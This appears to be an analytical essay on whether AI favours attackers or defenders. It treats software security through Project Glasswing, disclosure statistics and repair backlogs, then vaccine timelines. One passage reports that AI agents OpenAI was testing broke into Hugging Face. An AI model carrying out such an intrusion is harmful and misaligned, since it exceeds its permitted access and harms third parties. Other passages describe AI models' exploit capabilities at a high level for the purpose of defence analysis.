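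The pattern also applies only when the tool adds more of what already exists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish a change in quantity, such as building more battleships, from a change in quality, such as inventing a new kind of battleship. People have to learn tactics for a new kind of weapon by trial and error, which makes its effects much harder to predict. The software model therefore covers AI that finds more flaws of familiar kinds, but not AI that invents a new form of attack.

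### Winning at the end and losing on the way

Suppose that p starts at 0.1 in the example and rises by 0.1 a month for both sides. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows rises from 9 at the start to 25 after four months, then falls back to 9 after eight. Defenders with an eight-month window get past this peak, but a four-month window ends just when they are most exposed, so they can lose during the window even if they would win in the long run.

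A fast change also shortens the period of exposure. During the climb from 0.1 to 0.9, the attacker knows of about 20 flaws, on average, that the defender doesn't. An eight-month climb therefore creates about 160 "flaw-months" of exposure, compared with about 1,900 for an eight-year climb. Defenders would be safer overall with the faster change, unless attackers also learned to use their flaws 12 times as fast.

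Which side gets the tool first also matters. If the tool raises a side's chance of finding each flaw from 0.1 to 0.9, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows changes as follows.

| Who gets the tool first | Before | On the way | Once both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Both, improving together | 9 | 25 at the peak | 9 |
| Attackers | 9 | 81 | 9 |

Defenders who finish their search before attackers get the tool avoid the peak altogether, which is a good argument for giving defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game in which an AI lab's release policy determines how capable each side is. The attacker and the defender then race through the steps of exploiting or patching each flaw within a limited number of rounds. The model assumes the defender can see all the attacker's progress, which makes defence look easier than it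 is.

Some organisations will not use the tool even when everyone can buy it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations that lag behind in security. An organisation that still searches at 0.1 when attackers search at 0.9 is in the table's worst case, with 81 open flaws, until it catches up.

Some evidence comes from contests between AI agents that each defended one system while attacking another. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant advantage for attack once defenders also had to keep their services running. But the rounds lasted only 15 minutes, and longer attacks often didn't finish in time. Real attackers can take longer, and the models of 2025 were far less capable than today's.

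### When repairs are slow

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, but in practice someone still has to write, test and install a repair. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) considers defenders who use AI to attack their own systems and find the flaws first. Testing their own systems this way reduces the attacker's advantage but can't remove it, since attackers can adapt immediately while defenders have to make changes without breaking anything.

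Let r be the share of discovered flaws that defenders have actually repaired. In the 100-flaw example, the number open to the attacker becomes

100 × p × (1 − r × p).

If r is 1, this is the original formula. If r is a half, the number rises from 9.5 at p = 0.1 to 37.5 at 0.5 and 50 at 1, so there is no phase that favours defenders. Better searching by both sides can reduce the danger only if more than half of the flaws that defenders find are repaired.

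Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI to favour defence in the long run but thinks the transition will be rough. Attackers can work out a flaw from the patch that repairs it, so anyone who doesn't install the patch at once is in more danger than before. Repair is already slower than discovery. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which 23,019 finds had led to 88 advisories by the time of the post.

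### When new flaws keep appearing

The original model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers write new code every day, which can introduce more. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a steady supply of new flaws. Each flaw waits for a defender to discover it, then joins a queue for repair. Meanwhile, attackers who know about the flaw attract others, and each attacker leaves after exploiting it. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the spare repair capacity (the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

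In their example, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate 0.25 and the spare repair capacity 0.20, giving an average of 34 exploits per flaw. They then suppose that AI doubles what each side can do. Discovery rises to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Because the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws would still have few exploits, but a few would go undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that they would push the average up without limit.

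Giving both sides the same speed-up can lead to anything from a large gain for defenders to a disaster, depending on which rates AI changes. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so the difference between the two rates nearly quadruples. If attackers also leave twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. If new flaws also appear twice as fast, it gives 34 again, but with twice as many flaws in any period.

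The advice to defenders is more robust. A fixed budget does the most good when it makes the discovery rate match the spare repair capacity, so defenders should spend new AI labour on discovery or repair, whichever is slower.

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) also found that successful exploits can become more frequent when AI speeds up both sides equally. They tested their model on data on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that a few stayed open for a very long time. In experiments using the same data, a learning algorithm that kept adjusting the repair effort reduced the average number of open flaws by over 90% without a larger budget. This suggests defenders could gain a lot by managing repairs better, even before their tools improve.

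### A very large attack surface

An attack surface is everything an attacker could try to exploit. If it is large enough, two searchers will almost never find the same flaw. Suppose a system has a million flaws and each side finds 1,000. The two lists will probably share only one flaw, leaving 999 that only the attacker knows. If both sides get a tool that finds ten times as many flaws, that number rises to about 9,900. It would keep rising until each side was finding 500 times as many flaws as at the start, which may be well after a short crunch period has ended.

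Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that real software is close to this case, and that defenders rarely find the flaws attackers already know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite later RAND Corporation research that supports him but isn't conclusive. They agree that, if he is right, searching harder strongly favours attackers, but only up to a point. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects that tools will eventually find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software, but gives no date.

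But some flaws are easier to find than others, so two sides with the same tool will tend to find the same ones. In the 100-flaw example at p = 0.5, the attacker finds 25 flaws that the defender misses if the searches are independent, but none if both tools find identical flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human experts, which would favour defenders. General-purpose AI may especially help defenders if both sides use the same few models and defenders run them on their own code first.

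Some attack surfaces also grow without limit. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, where any harmful combination of words, documents and tools can be an attack. Defenders will eventually block every attack if the list of possible attacks is finite, repairs work and last, and each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding each remaining attack. If that chance is 10%, by the paper's formula, 93 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of blocking 100 attacks, and 185 are enough for a million. But a testing team would need to be vastly larger to keep a 10% chance of finding each of a million attacks.

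If the list of possible attacks keeps growing because the system accepts increasingly long inputs, defenders may eventually block each attack while another is always open. An attacker who needs only one way in can keep looking for it.

### The objection that there is no single balance

The models discussed so far cover one kind of attack and one pair of opponents. People who want to turn "the" balance towards defence usually mean a broader one. The Course Correct argues in a July 2026 essay, *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, that no such general balance exists.

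In a hypothetical example, Countryland faces a 3:1 balance if it wants half of mountainous Nationplace's land. The ratio for seizing everything might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard all its territory. A modest improvement in Nationplace's defences could therefore persuade Countryland to try for the whole country instead of half.

Each country can also attack the other. When Countryland attacks, the balance is 3:1 in favour of defence. When Nationplace attacks, it is 1:6, because Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its army for attack. The "compound" balance is the product of the two:

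3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2.

According to the essay, both countries have an incentive to attack when the product of the two balances is below one, even though Nationplace is easy to defend. If Countryland builds walls that improve the second balance to 1:1, the product becomes 3:1 and both countries should prefer to defend.

The product doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it combines both countries' incentives without showing what either would choose. Suppose Countryland would need $30 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend, while Nationplace would need $1 billion to attack and $10 billion to defend. The balances are still 3:1 and 1:6, but attacking would cost Countryland five times as much as defending.

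The compound balance is still useful for thinking about a shared tool. If AI reduces the cost of attack and defence by the same proportion for both countries, the balance stays at 1:2. If AI halves the cost of attack for both and leaves the cost of defence unchanged, the balance falls to 1:8, although neither country gains an advantage over the other.

A third country, Stateground, makes matters worse. It secretly owns biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's new walls remove that risk. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, averaging it with the improved 3:1 (using a geometric mean) gives about 1:4, so the region as a whole favours attack. The essay leaves open whether this is the right way to average, and accepts that the problem may disappear if people still cross the border in large numbers.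 The example is far-fetched, but a real defence could also protect its owner from the consequences of an attack.

### Defences that make war more likely

Missile defence is the essay's example of a protective technology that can be very destabilising. Suppose a country has a shield that can stop 100 warheads and its rival has 1,000. If the rival strikes first, 900 warheads get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads, it can stop the other 100. The shield is most useful to a country that strikes first, so the rival has reason to build more warheads or use them early.

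Defensive tools can also help attackers directly, in software and in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

A shift towards defence may not help if it is too small. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attack has only a moderate advantage. If attack starts out much easier than defence, a small shift towards defence could move states into that range.

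Older critics doubt that technology is as decisive as talk of a balance implies. Biddle, who helped build the 1991 invasion model, later argued that how an army uses its weapons matters more than which weapons it has. He made a similar point about Ukraine in a 2022 article for the politics website Good Authority, ranking skills, determination and tactics above the mix of weapons. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber examines technologies from railways to nuclear weapons and finds little evidence that their effect on the balance explains when states go to war. James Fearon suggested that an advantage for attack might even discourage war, because it makes the outcome more of a gamble, which cautious leaders avoid.

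These criticisms make it harder to draw conclusions about peace from a result about software flaws, but they don't refute Garfinkel and Dafoe, who also define a balance for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents. Even within computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments that attack has the advantage and nine that defence does. Biddle's point also weakens the assumption of equal tools, since a bank and a small hospital with the same AI model won't find and repair the same share of their flaws.

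The essay's author still considers some defensive acceleration very promising, especially in biotechnology, provided it is done carefully, on a large enough scale and with attention to the institutions around it. The objections about two-way conflict are much weaker when everyone knows who the attacker will be. A lone terrorist with an engineered virus has no territory to invade and no defences for a government to overcome, so there is no second balance to multiply by. Better vaccines also would not frighten the terrorist into striking first.

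## Software security: what defenders did with early access

In the models above, defenders do best when they get a new tool first and finish searching their code before attackers have it. Anthropic tried something close to this with real software in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected defenders early access to its general-purpose AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which had turned out to be unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

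### Who got the head start

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the terms of early access. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, got access. Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million in usage costs and to give another $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

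IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' head start would be short.

Defenders had no head start if attackers already had equally good tools. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Government testers did find a large gap in a related skill, turning known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which measures this skill, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos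 was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, although it succeeded in only three of ten attempts and nobody was defending the network. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different tasks, so these results don't refute Schneier, but they do suggest that the partners had a tool few attackers could match.

### How many more flaws the partners disclosed

A disclosed software flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and an entry in a public list. The entry shows the affected products, when the flaw became public and often who found it. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. He compared 13 firms that had the model (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that did not, for the six months before the launch and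 the six months after it.

His method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether disclosures grew faster at the firms with access. If N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, he estimates

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 before that. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, since Microsoft has far more code than a small router maker. The month effect removes anything that changed all the firms' numbers in the same month. Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures at the 13 firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. An average firm with access had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, and the estimate adds about 36.

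The increase was largest among flaws that could do the most damage, which rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as flaws that make a program crash. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports.

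When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms made little difference to the result. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave a much smaller β of 0.339, or an increase of about 40%. But that comparison ends in May, after two months of access, because some of the 26 firms may have joined in June. The gap between the partners and the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

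It is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos itself. The firms' own security teams found about four of the published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 after it. That rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase, or two fifths on a broader definition. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, though Mosk says independent researchers had no access to Mythos. Publicly available AI tools and the publicity around the launch may both have led more people to look for flaws in well-known products. The comparison with Chinese firms removes these influences only if they affected both groups equally.

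Most of the new outside reports came from people who were not credited with finding any flaws in 2024. Established researchers seem to have moved to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but if the shift is real, companies without the model also benefited.

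### What Chinese and Russian firms can show

Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Project Glasswing. They make many of the same kinds of product as the project's members, including phones, routers and operating systems. This makes them a better comparison group than American firms that might have had access without saying so.

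Mosk found no sign that Chinese officials began withholding flaws in April, which would have made the partners' increase look larger than it was. Companies in China must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules limit what anyone may share abroad. Chinese companies published 62 flaws in their own products per month after the launch, up from 46 before it, and the share published by independent bodies hardly changed. Mosk admits that any flaws the authorities withheld completely would not appear in public data.

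Chinese firms had Chinese AI models, so the comparison measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker tools, rather than over no AI at all. It also compares firms of very different sizes. The average Chinese firm had 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, and five companies accounted for about two thirds of all the Chinese flaws. Anthropic also chose partners with large security teams, so a hospital with the same model might gain much less.

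Including Russian firms left the estimate unchanged, because few of them publish CVEs and the nine in Mosk's sample had ten flaws between them in the whole year.

### Whether attackers did less damage

Mosk tracked attacks using two catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the other by the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.92 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

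This share can fall sharply even if attackers exploit just as many flaws as before, because it also falls when firms publish more flaws. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, which is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers again exploit 14, the share drops by 55%, to 0.64%.

That is roughly what happened. The firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, and the number did not change relative to the 26 large firms outside China. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share to dilution. Because the numbers are small, he can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. Each flaw also counts once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000, so the number of victims may have changed even though the count did not.

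The comparison of shares rests on very few cases. Attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the partners'. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products later, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the partners' products. Over three months, the fall relative to Chinese firms is no longer statistically significant, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

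The constant number of exploited flaws is still mildly good news. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, so twice as many disclosures could have led to many more attacks. A standard scoring system rated the added flaws as dangerous as earlier ones, and people published working attack code for them at about the usual rate, but attackers mostly left them alone. VulnCheck's own figures for the first half of 2026 also show far more CVEs but no growth in the number exploited, according to the podcast Open Source Security (2026). These figures are only partly independent confirmation, because Mosk uses VulnCheck's catalogue.

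The number of zero-days has not fallen. A fall would be a stronger result, because if the partners had been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, attackers should eventually have had fewer zero-days. Mosk thinks it may be too early to see a fall, since most of the zero-days used between April and September were probably developed before the launch. There are only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to see in half a year. Mosk writes in his abstract that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true of the additional flaws they fixed, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have used them.

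### Finding, attacking and repairing in controlled tests

Nobody knows how many flaws the software in Project Glasswing contained, but contest organisers can plant a known number. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' AI systems searched widely used open-source programs without human help. They found 54 of the planted flaws (about 77%) and patched 43 (about 61%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

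These numbers are good for defenders under the earlier 100-flaw model, because repair kept up with discovery. But the organisers checked the patches themselves, and no customer had to install one, so the result is better evidence about whether AI can write patches than about how quickly anyone would be safer.

BountyBench, a 2025 test, had the same AI agents exploit and repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. One coding agent from OpenAI repaired 90% of the flaws when told where to look, but exploited only 32.5%. Another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 67.5% and repaired fewer. Whether an agent was better at attack or defense therefore varied. Both agents succeeded only about 5% of the time when they had to find flaws on their own.

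These agents are far behind the models of 2026. A newer test, ExploitGym, uses 898 real flaws, and Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of them. But ExploitGym has no repair task, so it can't show whether attack or defence has improved faster.

### Where repairs pile up

The partners seem to have found flaws much faster than they published them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. This calculation is crude because the other partners publish flaws too, and a company can repair its own online services without telling anyone.

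Mosk found no sign that repairs had slowed down. The firms with access fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, as quickly as before. Makers of Linux systems still took a median of one day to pass on other people's fixes. Both measures cover only flaws that were eventually fixed and disclosed. Before the launch, the firms had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days.

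Repair is a bigger problem in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own search of open-source code with Mythos and other Claude models. The totals as of 2 November are below.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
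| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

More than half of the reports, 3,225, went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

The growth of these numbers is discouraging. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's totals in September were 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. By November the models had added about 57 candidates for every new patch.

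In the earlier model with slow repairs, better searching by both sides reduces the danger only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, though this somewhat understates their repair rate because many reports were new. Garrity's September count includes roughly 2,300 reported flaws, and even if all 629 patches were for those, the share would be only 27%. Unless maintainers catch up, open-source code is in the range where giving both sides a better tool helps attackers.

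Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, thinks the real record is worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his November count of Anthropic's public ledger. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and only 217 were marked as fixed. He has not been able to reconcile the ledger with the higher number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard. In September he found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge, but they agree that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as the models report them.

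Who owns the code seems to make a large difference to how quickly defenders patch flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker public model. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is because companies were repairing their own code, while volunteers had to handle reports from strangers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

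### The view from curl

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs inside a great many other products. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Anthropic offered him access to Mythos, but after delays a third party ran the scan for him. Of the five flaws the model reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the excitement about the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt for sure".

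His result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos would find hundreds of serious holes in any program. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because people had already searched curl unusually hard. Many flaws also remained. A month later, Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 mentioned 18 security flaws waiting for the next release, and he saw no reason to expect a slowdown. A security engineer in a project linked to OpenAI had spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, including one confirmed security flaw. In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix 22 security flaws, one of them significant (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

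In November curl tried Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects and sends its findings to the maintainers (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). It sent curl 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Volunteers spend time on each false alarm. If checking a report takes two hours, 45 reports take more than two working weeks, so a scan that is easy to run can create a lot of work for maintainers.

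OpenSSH is software that administrators use to log in to remote computers. Its developers have seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then found the same one independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 13 November. They plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Such overlap helps defenders only if they fix flaws promptly. If a flaw goes unfixed for months, overlap makes it more likely that an attacker will find it before it is fixed.

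### From a patch to a protected computer

After a maintainer writes a fix, somebody has to release it and somebody else has to install it. The software industry has sped up releases. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 at once, the latest of several records according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). It fixed nearly 1,100 in November.

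Microsoft credits AI for the increase, but the administrators who test and install its updates did not become ten times as fast. They can't safely skip the tests. In April 2026, a Windows update made some servers that manage company logins restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). Those customers decide whether to take the risk. One under attack might reasonably install a patch early, while a hospital might prefer to wait.

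Administrators can also choose what to install first. Of roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned by mid-November 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Starting with those is sensible and can help organisations cope with a flood of patches. But a flaw gets onto the list only after somebody has noticed an attack, so the list can't protect the first victims. A source of more detailed guidance has also shrunk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used to add severity scores and other details to most CVEs, but in the spring of 2026 it said it would concentrate on the more important ones because it could not keep up.

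A fix can be installed within hours when one company controls the software. In October a researcher showed that eight keys, six used to vouch for websites and two for software, were so weak that anyone could work them out. Chrome's makers blocked them within two hours and Mozilla in under three. Hackaday expected software other than browsers to take much longer. In November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes for a flaw in Java, which many company servers use to run programs, on the day the flaw became public. But each owner had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including inside packaged copies of other programs (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 20 November).

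### How quickly attackers move

Attackers never exploit most flaws, but they exploit the rest early. Mosk looked at all the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers had exploited by late October 2026. Of the flaws at the Glasswing firms, attackers had already exploited 57% by the time they became public. For the 26 other large firms outside China, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was six days, and for most of the remaining firms it was 17 days. The true times are shorter, since evidence appears only after an attack has begun.

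Anthropic says serious flaws that Mythos found take an average of two weeks to patch. A study that Mosk cites found that after investigators detect an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the median wait for a patch is nine days and the mean is 34. The owner then has to install it. If attackers start six days after a patch comes out and a company installs its patches after 14, the company's margin is minus eight days for each flaw that attackers choose to use. A head start in finding flaws improves this margin only if the finder keeps the flaw secret until a patch exists and owners then install it within days.

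When attackers began exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. That is a short deadline for a large organisation, but still too long to protect anyone attacked on the first day.

Some defenders had no warning. Google's security researchers found that a group they suspect of links to China had been exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages companies' virtual computers, since at least early September, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Broadcom, which owns VMware, was one of Glasswing's launch partners and had been given early access about five months before the attacks began. The case shows that a partner with early access to the model could still miss a flaw that an attacker found, though one case doesn't show that the model is weak.

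AI is also beginning to speed up attackers. Google and its security firm Mandiant reported in November that some attackers now let AI agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. In at least one operation, the agents turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Mosk suggests that attackers ignored the added flaws because they have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets. If AI does most of the work of an attack, attackers may be able to exploit many more of the flaws that defenders publish, and a list of 95,000 flaws would then be more dangerous than it was in 2026.

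The clearest example of an attack at machine speed came from AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Both responses were quick by the usual standards, but they came after the attack had ended. A two-week repair cycle would not have stopped it, because defenders would have had to notice the agents within hours and cut them off.

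### Organisations that update last

Average times don't show which organisations are most at risk. In November attackers planted malicious code in an Optimizely tool that many websites use to test different versions of their pages. The code reached 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. Part of it attacked visitors' old iPhones and iPads through flaws in versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. Apple's newer software did not protect people who had not installed it, and the attackers evidently thought there were still enough of them to be worth attacking.

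Some equipment is so old that patching it is no longer realistic. In the same month, the security company SonicWall urged customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately instead of waiting for more updates. Customers have to pay for the replacements and get them installed. Help Net Security also interviewed the head of a business that connects machines to the internet about devices that stay in service for 20 years. A device like that may outlast its manufacturer, leaving nobody to release patches for AI to install.

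Project Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies, which is defensible because their software runs almost everywhere. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, thousands of hospitals don't have to find it themselves. But each hospital still has to install the fix, and its administrators now have many more patches to test with the same staff. Mosk did not measure installation, so his results show only how safe the newest version of a program is, and attackers can still target people running older versions. Automatic updates may be the easiest way to help these organisations because, like the firewall that Microsoft switched on by default in 2004, they don't require hospital staff to find time.

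## Biology: which steps of defence AI can shorten

Automatic updates can protect a million computers overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer because it has to go through human trials and then reach the public. The first Covid-19 vaccines provide the best record, with dates, of how long each step takes when governments are willing to spend almost anything.

### How the days went in 2020

The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a vaccine. It used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

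| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| First batch and permission to test it | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparing the final one | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Final trial, up to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Application and authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought the authorisation forward to 16 December. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine sooner, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out, and began vaccinating the public six days later.

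The two days are somewhat misleading, because researchers had done most of the design before the pandemic. They had spent years on mRNA and on related coronaviruses, and they knew which viral protein to target. Other diseases are much harder. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, pointed out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for 40 years. The virus infects the immune cells that a vaccine relies on. Better design tools would have saved almost no time in 2020, but they might save decades on a disease like HIV.

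The final trial shows why some steps resist any speed-up. Volunteers took two doses 28 days apart, and Moderna's main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. Each volunteer's first six weeks therefore contributed nothing to it. After that, the researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in daily life. If a trial needs C cases among n people who received a placebo, and a share λ of them falls ill each day, it lasts roughly

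42 + C / (n × λ) days.

Moderna gave a placebo to about 15,000 people, and 90 of them had fallen ill by the first results. If one in 10,000 fell ill each day (an assumed rate), the formula gives 102 days, close to the actual 112. Doubling the number of volunteers would cut that to 72 days, but adding more could not bring it below 42. US regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the volunteers, or about 88 days from the first dose. They could accept less, but they would have to judge how much risk healthy people should bear.

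AI could probably save more time on the steps before the final trial, which involve a lot of planning, paperwork and analysis. If AI had halved the 63 days and the 133 days and made design instant, Moderna's vaccine would have been ready in early September instead of mid-December. These are generous assumptions, since people still had to make the first batch and watch the first volunteers for side effects. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it would still have taken eight months.

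Manufacturing doesn't appear in the table because it overlapped with the trials. Governments paid companies to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, Pfizer had to halve its target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million. Snyder-Beattie recalls that some of the vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries. Distribution then took longer than everything before it. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

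### What the 100 Days Mission would have to cut

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries adopted in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the genome's publication to authorisation, so meeting the target would mean cutting about 240 days. Design and the first batch took 65 days, which would leave 35 for all trials and authorisation.

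Doing the same steps faster can't close that gap, since the final trial alone took 112 days. The mission's supporters therefore want to do much of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines against each virus family likely to cause a pandemic, and keep trial sites and factories ready. Regulators could then authorise a vaccine on early evidence, such as the antibodies it produces, and collect the rest while people were being vaccinated.

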